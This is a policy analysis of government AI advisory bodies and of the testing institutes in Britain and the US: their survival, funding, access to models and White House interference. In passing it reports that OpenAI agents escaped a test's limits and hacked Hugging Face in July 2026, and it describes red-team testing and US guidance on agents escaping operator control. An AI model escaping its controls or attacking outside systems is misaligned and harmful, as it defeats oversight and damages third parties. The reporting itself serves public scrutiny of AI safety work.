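The eight open-ended bodies did worse by the standard their governments set for them. Two are active, Canada's body gained new members in 2025, and the British, Austrian and Australian bodies have ended. The American committee and Singapore's council may still exist, but there is no good evidence that either is operating.

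Only the NSCAI and the CDEI had full-time staff and an identifiable budget of their own. Both had some influence, but the CDEI did not survive. The French and Danish councils had fewer resources but were more secure, because they were attached to older institutions that their governments need for work on medicine and bioethics. Attachment to an older institution most closely matches survival, though the French committee still went more than a year without members.

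### Parliaments, replies and information

Reporting to a legislature made little difference by itself. New York's task force sent its report to the council's speaker as well as the mayor, and the National AI Advisory Committee reported to Congress, but neither legislature had a pending bill that could include the advice. The NSCAI's proposals, by contrast, went to committees that had to write a defence bill every year.

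Legislators can help a council even when no one is required to respond to its advice. In November 2023 the Danish council presented five recommendations on children's lives online to parliament's committee on digital affairs. The committee asked the responsible minister to comment, and the minister warmly welcomed them in Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Udvalget for Digitalisering og It*. Welcoming the recommendations is far from adopting them, but the minister might not have responded at all without the committee's request.

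No government was legally required to reply to any of the twelve bodies. The British government promised to answer the CDEI within six months but missed that deadline for both of the CDEI's main reviews. This one case doesn't show whether a binding duty to reply would work.

None of the twelve is known to have had a legal right to demand documents either, so that power cannot explain why some did better than others. The National Data Guardian also lacks it, and this became a problem in 2026. Her office advises on the NHS Federated Data Platform, a system that helps health organisations use the data they hold. The office had reviewed an official privacy assessment, which stated that only NHS staff with a legitimate need could see information that identified patients. Press reports then revealed that some outside contractors could see it too.

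The National Data Guardian (2026) said in a June statement that her office had not known this and had asked for an explanation. In its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request*, NHS England maintained that it had always been open about suppliers' access on its website, but it accepted that the assessment was wrong and apologised. It said that contractors had the access for specific technical purposes, under its direction, and that the access was technically necessary. The National Data Guardian wrote in July that her office could not independently verify that it was necessary.

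She got an answer in about two months, whereas New York's task force waited almost a year for its first examples. Many people had written to her office, which probably put more pressure on NHS England than an unpublished letter would have. But neither body had the power to investigate on its own.

### Who was waiting for the advice

Four bodies had someone waiting to use their advice from the start. EU officials were preparing a law, congressional committees a defence bill, Singapore's regulator a voluntary code and Austrian officials a national strategy. The EU and American bodies' advice became law, and Austrian officials at least named their council's white paper as a basis for the strategy. Singapore's regulator had begun its code before the council existed, so how much the council contributed is unknown.

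An ethics body's advice has only as much force as the document that adopts it. Advice that made it into the AI Act had much more force than advice in Austria's strategy, which had no budget.

The CDEI had mixed luck. Ministers had largely settled their online safety bill before it reported on targeting. For its algorithm register, it had a willing partner in the Cabinet Office but needed a rule to bring in other departments.

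### The CDEI and the National Data Guardian

The Guardian gained a statutory basis in December 2018, which the CDEI never had. The CDEI proved less secure despite its larger budget, which was £4.5 million in 2021/22, five times the £900,000 for the Guardian's work in 2024–25. According to the National Data Guardian's *Annual report 2024-25* (2025), the Guardian employs no staff and holds no budget. The health ministry holds the money and NHS England hosts her office, although she often has to challenge both.

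The UK Parliament's *Health and Social Care (National Data Guardian) Act 2018* (2018) sets rules on several matters that ministers could change by announcement at the CDEI. The Secretary of State "must appoint" a Guardian, can remove one only for being unable, unwilling or unfit to do the job, and must lay the Guardian's annual report before Parliament. But the act does not fix a budget and requires ministers to pay only what they consider appropriate, so they could still leave the office very short of money.

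The Guardian has also had some influence. Health and care organisations must assess their own data security each year with a toolkit that the NHS originally based on the Guardian's ten standards. In September 2024 the NHS began moving larger organisations to a general government framework for cyber security, which did not fully cover those standards. The Guardian's office helped develop an extra section on using and sharing information appropriately. This is the office's own account, but it describes a specific change in official practice.

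The statute is only one difference between the two. The Guardian also has a narrower subject, on which ministers need patients' trust. The office will face a harder test in spring 2027. Nicola Byrne's second and final term as Guardian ends in March, and ministers plan to merge NHS England, which hosts the office, into the health ministry by April. The act requires ministers to appoint a successor but sets no deadline, so the office could lose its host and, for a while, have no Guardian.

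### New York's task force and the NSCAI

The NSCAI and New York's task force both had a statute and an end date, so those features cannot explain why the NSCAI had more influence. The task force lacked money, access to information, independence from the mayor, and a reader who needed its report. Because the two bodies differed in so many ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

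The NSCAI's own record is more useful evidence because the same commissioners and staff made all its proposals. Proposed changes that fitted into the annual defence bill did better than requests for large sums or a new academy. This suggests that it mattered a good deal whether someone was already waiting to use a proposal.

Access was the more immediate problem in New York, but a full list might not have been enough, because the city council had already dropped its own disclosure plan and did not return to it until after the official report.

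### The CDEI and the EU's expert group

The EU's group lasted two years and the CDEI about six, but the EU's group had more effect on the law. Its end date probably helped, because its guidelines and recommendations were ready before officials started drafting.

Ministers took more than three years to adopt the CDEI's best idea, compulsory transparency, and departments were slow to comply even then. If the centre had closed after its 2020 review with no successor, there might have been nobody to keep pressing for it. A fixed term therefore suits a body whose advice somebody else is ready to carry out, but not one that has to keep pushing departments that would rather ignore it.

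Stix warned in 2021 that new AI institutions would be difficult to change once set up, but the CDEI was easy to change and the EU group closed. Stix also noted that governments often turn to existing institutions and policy texts when something unexpected happens, because that is quicker than developing new ones. The EU group's text fits that idea, since officials could still use it after the group closed.

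### Changes of government, ministry and fashion

Changes of governing party explain little about which bodies survived. Conservative ministers set up the CDEI, dropped its planned statute, closed its board and renamed it. Labour split up its staff six months after taking office, but little of the original design was left by then. Denmark got a government led by a different party five months after its council began, and the council is still working. In Australia, a new minister from the same party as the previous one ended the body.

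New ministers better explain the British and Australian cases. But ministers change so often that any long-lived body, including those that survive, will have dealt with several.

Reorganisation of the host ministry made closure easier but did not make it necessary. The Danish council moved between hosts and kept its chair and remit. The CDEI moved to a new department, DSIT, in 2023 and lost its board within months. Officials divided its staff when DSIT expanded its digital service. The abolition of DSIT cannot have caused this, because it came eighteen months afterwards. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (informationmatters, 2026) reports that the abolition was sudden even for the ministry, which had opened a call for evidence on data sovereignty only a week earlier.

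Absorption also made the remaining work easier to set aside. In May 2026, Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* reported that DSIT had redirected its work on ethics guidance to speed up the replacement of outdated computer systems. That may have been sensible, but a separate ethics body would probably have objected in public. With no such body, the minister, Ian Murray, could simply explain the decision in a letter to a parliamentary committee.

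Another possible cause is the attention that general-purpose AI attracted after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The government partly endorsed this explanation in October 2025, when Murray, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, attributed the gradual change in the CDEI's functions to "changes in the data and AI landscape" and maintained that the 2024 renaming had not altered its remit.

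The dates do not fit this explanation very well. Five of the twelve bodies had ended by the close of 2021. The statement that gave the CDEI a new role and dropped its statute, republished by Parallel Parliament (2021), came fourteen months before ChatGPT. The staff numbers do not fit well either. The centre reported 46 staff in 2021, but another ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament gives 29.9 full-time equivalent staff in spring 2023. A year later there were 32.9. The 2021 figure may be a headcount, which would exaggerate the fall, but the centre seems to have shrunk mostly before the new interest in AI and grown slightly during it.

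The shift better explains what governments set up next. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI in the same year it closed the CDEI's board, and Australia chose a safety institute over an advisory body. France, by contrast, made its pilot ethics committee permanent in 2024.

### A check against the OECD's database

The twelve are mostly well-known bodies, which tend to leave more documents and provoke more arguments. The OECD's public database of AI policies covers more than 80 jurisdictions, so it should help correct for this. Five of its council entries, from Austria, Canada, Denmark, Egypt and Singapore, make up a small convenience sample. A council counts as active in 2025 or 2026 if evidence from outside the database, such as an appointment or a publication, shows that it was.

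Three of the five councils pass. In March 2026, Denmark's ethics centre signed an annual report covering the council, and Canada renewed its council's membership in March 2025. Egypt's council, which the OECD's *National Council for AI* describes as a coordinating or advisory body that reports to a ministry, issued a second national AI strategy in January 2025. Austria's council fails because it lapsed years ago, and Singapore's fails because there is no recent evidence of its members at work.

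Four of these councils are also among the twelve, so the sample cannot show how more obscure ones have fared. It is more useful for checking the database. National contact points and OECD analysts submit the entries, and governments do not have to report that a council has stopped meeting. The Danish entry is years out of date. OECD's *Conseil consultatif en matière d'IA*, the French-language entry for Canada's council, has a blank status field, and the OECD entries for Singapore's and Austria's councils give no end date.

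A survival rate based on these entries would therefore be too high. A sounder method would be to list every advisory body in the database that began between 2017 and 2020, pick thirty at random and look for dated minutes, appointments, opinions or accounts. Bodies with none of these should be recorded as "no evidence of activity", because some may still meet in private.

### How far twelve cases can go

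With only twelve bodies, a neat pattern could easily be luck. Three of the twelve had a clear effect on a law or official rule, and two of those three were among the four with a fixed term. There are 220 ways to pick three bodies out of twelve, and 52 of them include at least two of the four fixed-term bodies, so chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 24% of the time. The calculation is the same for the four bodies that had a waiting user from the start.

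The case that a waiting user mattered therefore depends less on the count than on documents such as the preamble of the AI Act, which names the expert group. Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone deciding now which bodies had a waiting user already knows which ones succeeded.

Some features also occur together too often to separate their effects. All three statutes are American, so any apparent effect of having a statute could be due to American politics. All the fixed-term bodies had finished by the end of 2021, before governments' interest in AI grew, so they never faced the pressures of later years.

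Governments may also keep the bodies that trouble them least. If so, the French and Danish councils might have survived because they had so little influence, and their hosts would deserve less of the credit. The French committee can take up subjects on its own initiative, as CCNEN notes, and it issued a joint press release with the bioethics committee in April 2026 (CCNE 2026), but it has had little time to cause trouble.

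In June 2025 the Danish council assessed a bill on the powers of the police intelligence service because the government had introduced it without a data ethics assessment. Dataetisk Råd's *Dataetisk konsekvensvurdering af lovforslag om Politiets Efterretningstjeneste (PET)* (2025) found serious problems, and the council sent it directly to a parliamentary committee. The National Data Guardian has also opposed ministers. Written evidence on the 2026 Health Bill, published by the UK Parliament, records that she advised removing a power to declare that sharing patients' data does not breach any duty of confidence.

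So the surviving bodies do speak up, but ministers can reject their advice with little consequence. Australia's cancelled body best fits the suspicion, because its members might have defended rules that the new minister did not want.

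## Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no more legal protection than the CDEI had. Ministers created it by announcement in 2023 and could close it in the same way. It has lasted through three prime ministers so far. It has technical experts, far more money than the CDEI started with, and findings that ministers want. Its main weakness is that companies choose whether to let it test their models before release. In September 2026 the White House asked two of the most important companies not to allow this testing.

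### From safety to security, 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak's government turned the £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent institute in November 2023. It mainly tests advanced models before their makers release them. A company gives the institute's researchers early access to a model, and the researchers try to get it to do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer system or explaining how to make a biological weapon. If they succeed, the company can improve its safeguards before launch. Ministers also find out what the model can do before criminals and hostile states can try it.

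Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election, but renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) presented this as a clarification, saying the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with military scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its work did not centre on free speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

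This was a bigger change than Kyle admitted. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also maintained that it had focused on security from the start. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that Sunak had also assigned it social questions, including whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services.

Kyle wrote that his department, DSIT, dealt with bias elsewhere, partly through its work on AI assurance. A month earlier, DSIT had broken up the CDEI's successor and moved the assurance staff to its AI Opportunities Unit. AISI therefore did not take over the CDEI's old subject, although by then it was much better known than the CDEI.

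When Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in July 2026, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office. More exactly, it joined a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also contains 10 Downing Street, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. AISI remained distinct, keeping its name and continuing to test models under its own directors. At the end of November, its website still described it as part of DSIT.

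### Leaders, staff and money

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell direct the institute, and the minister responsible for it is Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet. AISI now sits alongside the prime minister's AI Taskforce, which is in charge of AI strategy and of getting public services to use AI. The taskforce reports to Narayan and the head of the civil service, and its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to Burnham. The July announcement moved responsibility for AISI to the new office but did not give the institute a direct reporting line to Burnham.

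Some of the people who built the institute have left their posts. Jade Leung was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now AISI's vice-chair and also advises the taskforce on security. Geoffrey Irving is no longer chief scientist.

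Narayan (2026), in the 12 October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said AISI had "over a hundred" technical experts, more than twice the CDEI's entire staff in 2021. AISI's current funding is less clear. The £100 million was a grant to the 2023 taskforce, not a yearly budget. Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, but it is a small part of a large department, and ministers could cut its money without a separate vote in Parliament.

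### What it offers that the CDEI did not

| | CDEI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 in 2021 | Over 100 technical experts in October 2026 |
| Money | £4.5 million in 2021/22 | Began with the taskforce's £100 million |
| Main product | Reviews and recommendations | Tests of AI models |
| Who uses it | Departments and regulators, some of them reluctant | Ministers, security agencies and AI companies |
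| Statute | None | None |
| Right to demand information | None | None |

The difference in what CDEI and AISI produce probably matters most. CDEI's recommendations usually meant extra work for a department, such as publishing records of its algorithms. AISI produces test results, which require nothing of ministers and answer questions they already have. Without AISI, those answers would have to come from the company selling the model. In a written answer of April 2026, Narayan said the institute's role was to build up evidence on the risks to inform the government's decisions. He also told a committee of the UK Parliament that AISI talks to Ofcom, the online safety regulator, so that Ofcom can act earlier.

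AISI also makes tools for others to use, the best known of which is Inspect, a free software framework for testing models. A researcher writes a set of tasks, and Inspect runs them on a model, records what the model does, and applies a scoring rule to determine whether each attempt succeeded. Another laboratory can then run the same tasks on a different model and compare the results. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, and ten other countries have set up organisations like AISI, often with British help.

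Another product is the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote with advice from a panel nominated by over thirty governments. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, argue that AISI gives Britain influence abroad, as do the country's own AI companies. They note that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to test both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release.

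Some of this evidence comes from sources with ties to the institute. Cavanaugh is a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which his article with Camilleri lists as part of the network that grew up around AISI. The claim that AISI's early tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities comes from the annual report of DSIT, the institute's former host ministry. The spread of Inspect is better evidence, because foreign governments had no reason to adopt a British tool unless they found it useful.

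It is also hard to say what would have happened without AISI. The big AI companies test their own models before release and hire outside firms to do the same, so they would have found some of those vulnerabilities anyway. AISI's distinctive contribution is probably that the government learns about vulnerabilities directly from its own staff.

### No right to test

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Labour had planned a bill that would have given it that power, but Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that ministers kept putting it off, partly because they feared a backlash from the Trump administration.

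This does not stop all testing. In 2025 Kyle promised that the institute would examine models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download an open model, so AISI needs no permission to test one. It can also test many closed models after release, as an ordinary customer. But by then the public can use them too, and customers normally get a version with safety filters, which can hide what the underlying system can do.

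MPs were already worried about relying on goodwill. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough and requested an answer by 18 September. Less than a week after that deadline, it emerged that the voluntary system could also fail because of a third party.

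### The interruption of September 2026

The Trump administration had already blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, tried to get an exemption, but a source cited in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the administration lifted the controls on both models at the end of the month.

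The September restriction affected AISI more directly. An early sign came when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", so AISI could not test it even as a customer. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two versions of GPT-6. Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York the same day.

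Two days later Politico revealed that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied, while OpenAI declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had held a model back from the institute.

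A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official also said, more bluntly, that it was "because they're American companies". The security reason is a serious one, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in American networks, and the government would want to fix them before anyone else, including an ally, had the same tool.

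The official also called the review "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos and Fable earlier in the year, unless American agencies had reviewed those models first. Either way, Britain could cite no agreement that guaranteed access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position after private lobbying by Narayan, and that AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher's summary in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Butcher calls the September instruction an order, but the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), describes a request. The White House did not need an order, because the companies had no legal duty to give AISI anything and could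 agree to a request without breaking British law.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld earlier in September. It is not certain that AISI missed any tests of OpenAI or Google DeepMind models.

It is also unclear how much credit Narayan deserves. The administration was becoming more interested in AI safety at the time. Two days before the Telegraph's report, the administration's new AI task force told developers to report security incidents. American agencies may also have finished their own reviews. Lobbying by a Cabinet minister probably helped, but Starmer had more authority, and his lobbying in June seems to have been less successful.

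### The measures of 12 October

The day after the Telegraph's report, the government announced measures against AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation" of models, following work with developers and the US government. It did not name the models or say whether they had been released, so the Telegraph remains the main source for the return of early access.

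The announcement gave AISI the additional job of working out, with the National Cyber Security Centre, how the state should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents. Such an incident might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. In his speech the same day, Narayan promised the institute "a significant role" in shaping technical standards. Britain also planned to make AI a central subject of its G20 presidency in 2027.

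Neither task came with new legal powers. According to Butcher, the Telegraph had expected Narayan to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. In the official text, the government said only that it would "explore strengthening" the bill and look at how organisations could report near misses. Even the expected amendments, which would have covered bodies such as hospitals and utilities, would not have obliged an AI company to give AISI a model.

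Narayan compared the moment to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He argued that Parliament's earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for hiring experts, but the inspectors also had a legal right to enter a mill without the owner's permission. AISI has many more experts than the first inspectorate but no equivalent right, so it depends on AI companies to give it access.

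### AISI and Parliament

No act requires the institute to report to Parliament, and its dealings with MPs have been patchy. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the future of work. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to de Zoete that AISI had not confirmed the request for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date during the party conference season, when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

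AISI's move between departments at the time may explain some of the delay. But Byrne had objected in 2018 that the CDEI had no statutory basis, and the delay was a small example of why that matters. Without a statute, a committee can put pressure on an institute that ignores it but cannot point to a duty the institute has broken. Having MPs on several committees who knew and relied on its work would also help AISI if ministers ever decided to shrink it.

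On 30 November, AISI published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) on its website. Civil servants normally advise ministers in private, so a published letter is unusual. It gives AISI a public voice that testing alone does not, but it gives the institute no new authority, and Burnham has no legal duty to reply.

### Close to the prime minister

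The case for the Cabinet Office is that a unit near the prime minister is harder to ignore. When the UK government announced the AI Taskforce, it cited the COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce as proof of what a unit can achieve when it answers clearly to the prime minister. AISI shares an office with the new taskforce and has a minister at the Cabinet table, which the CDEI never had of its own. When a foreign government cuts off access to models, a prime minister or Cabinet member is more likely to respond than the head of a technical unit.

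Darren Jones wanted the CDEI in the Cabinet Office so that it could examine other departments. That reason matters less for AISI, which mostly examines companies' models.

However, AISI's new neighbour, the AI Taskforce, might want to borrow its engineers. The Taskforce's main job is to spread the use of AI and promote growth. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute's technical staff are its most important asset, and warn that leading the adoption of AI in public services would overstretch them. The institute might also find it awkward to report that a system it had helped to deploy was dangerous.

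The case against the move is that the next prime minister can rearrange anything the current one puts at the centre. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, calls the breakup of DSIT a mistake. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and DSIT had just got through the disruption of being set up. Narayan now has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. Dunlop also doubts that being at the centre guarantees results, since the digital service struggled to modernise government when it was in the Cabinet Office.

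Research on other public bodies supports part of this warning, since AISI gets plenty of media attention and will reach the riskiest age for American agencies, about five years, in November 2028. But AISI has already survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, and abolishing it would be much more visible than dividing up the CDEI's staff was. If a serious AI incident followed, the government would have to explain why it had dismissed its own testers.

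AISI seems more likely to decline quietly than to be abolished. Much of its influence has depended on individuals, such as Leung, who advised the prime minister while helping to run the institute. The government has promised Burnham a new AI adviser but has not said the adviser will come from AISI.

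## The American testing center at the Commerce Department

AISI's American counterpart began in the same year and does much the same work, but it has far less money and a less settled place in government. It has had three names since 2023, but only the second came with a major change in its remit. In 2026 it lost two directors within four months, reportedly had to stop publishing reports on leading AI models, and came under closer White House control. Several parts of the government want a say in how the United States tests advanced AI, so these changes were not due to a lack of interest in its work.

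### Three names, one real change of remit

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that also supports the National AI Advisory Committee. Its original purpose was to understand and define the risks of AI and offer guidance on reducing them, according to a Nextgov description reproduced in PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute*. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it.

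The institute had an uncertain start under President Donald Trump and was absent from an international AI summit in Paris in early 2025. That May, two people familiar with the plans told Axios that it would be renamed the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and one of them had seen a draft press release that gave it largely the same responsibilities (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

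The renamed center stayed in NIST and continued some of its earlier work, testing models under voluntary agreements and writing guidelines. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Lutnick promised that "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*), but the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone.

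The purpose of the work did change. NIST (2025) described the new center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. It would concentrate on "demonstrable" dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would look for hidden back doors in rival countries' AI. It also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That last task is odd for a testing body, because its findings might give a foreign regulator a reason to act. MacKenzie was right about the tests, but the center now also had to advocate for American companies.

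At the end of September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The change gave CAISI its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now called *Super intelligence*. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost identical to the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

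| Name | Period | Change of remit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | 2023 to June 2025 | Created to study AI risks and advise on reducing them |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Narrower focus on national security; new duties to serve industry, assess foreign AI and oppose foreign regulation |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | None of substance |

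### April to August 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic, became the center's director and lost the job four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. The dismissal is well documented, but outsiders cannot easily confirm the motive.

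Chris Fall took over the same month. Fall had been advising the deputy commerce secretary and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. In early May the center announced that it would test models from more companies, which Fall called an expansion "at a critical moment". According to Transformer, the new agreements were with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department removed the details from its website later that month without explanation. The testing may well have continued, since taking down the details does not cancel the agreements.

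On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings on the capabilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the newspaper's sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the government carried out a new executive order on AI.

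That order gives some idea of the reasoning. It made several agencies responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides when the government may share its assessments with AI developers and researchers, according to Senator Budd's office (2026). A detailed account of how well a model breaks into computers could help an attacker, which is a good reason to keep some results secret. But secrecy can also hide results that are merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies.

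Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked on 30 June for publication to resume. In his letter, he argued that open findings help other researchers and cited the center's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST had published on 1 May (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

Fall resigned in July, after three months. A department spokesperson confirmed that Arvind Raman became the center's acting director while continuing to run NIST, its parent institute. An unnamed official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still had none in early November. NIST's work ranges from atomic clocks to fire safety, so Raman can give the center only part of his time.

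According to the Associated Press, Congress first asked about the missing reports in August, although Budd had written earlier. Lawmakers were also attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). That month the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, in which the center has a role, but it had not released the text by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

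The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore could not see the rules for the tests or many of the results.

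### What the center still publishes

The Associated Press's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The center's page links to an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the halt was reported. Either the instruction never covered such models or officials made an exception. GLM-5.2 is an open model, so a report on it reveals less than one on an unreleased model that an American company has shared in confidence.

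The center has also kept writing guidance. In October it published ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that break out of their operators' controls, including notifying the government of an incident and sharing information about it publicly. The practices appear in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency).

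On 24 November the center released a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using an AI model. Researchers can measure uplift by giving one group of beginners a model and another group only ordinary internet access, then comparing how far each gets with the same laboratory task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

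Guidance is useful to companies and other testers, but it does not show the public which models are dangerous. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets standards. The American government now explains how to run some AI equivalents of a crash test, but people outside government have less chance of seeing how the newest models performed.

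### Ten million dollars a year

The center gets $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). That is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would put AISI's budget at around $80 million. Congress also allowed the NSCAI up to $10 million from the 2019 defence budget, but the NSCAI only had to write reports. Testing costs more because it needs a lot of computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

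The gap with Britain is surprising because the United States is home to most of the companies whose models need testing. The center can make up for some of the gap with help from NIST's other laboratories and from outside partners. Its remit includes joint evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments. NIST also lists joint work with AISI, a research agreement with the non-profit OpenMined, and an agreement to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI. But partners have their own priorities, and a small team with no permanent director is poorly placed to argue with them.

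### Two accounts of the White House link

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Its source, an unnamed White House official, blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been in April, the month Burns lost the job. Reuters repeated the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach either side for comment.

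In November two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, gave the Associated Press a slightly different account. They said that officials at the center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts have staff answering to the White House, but the former officials described an informal arrangement, while the other account describes a planned transfer of three people. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Officially, little has changed, and in late November the center's page still placed it in NIST and listed Kratsios's office among the bodies it coordinates with.

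According to ABC News, critics fear that political control could lead officials to alter or tone down findings on subjects such as biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. The June halt supports the critics' concern, but it also shows that the White House could stop reports while the center answered to Commerce. Moving the staff would probably make such interference less visible, because no second department would be involved to object.

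Others think the center could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to Trump. This is plausible, since the White House decides on the testing framework and a remote office in NIST could easily miss those discussions. But no extra money had appeared by November. Access also depends on who holds the White House jobs. *Trump didn't think fired US cyber director Sean Cairncross was 'good enough'* (Combs, 2026) reports that Trump had dismissed Cairncross by 20 November and chosen Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, to replace him. The dismissal came less than six weeks after the report of the planned move. Cairncross's office had made the September request that interrupted British testing.

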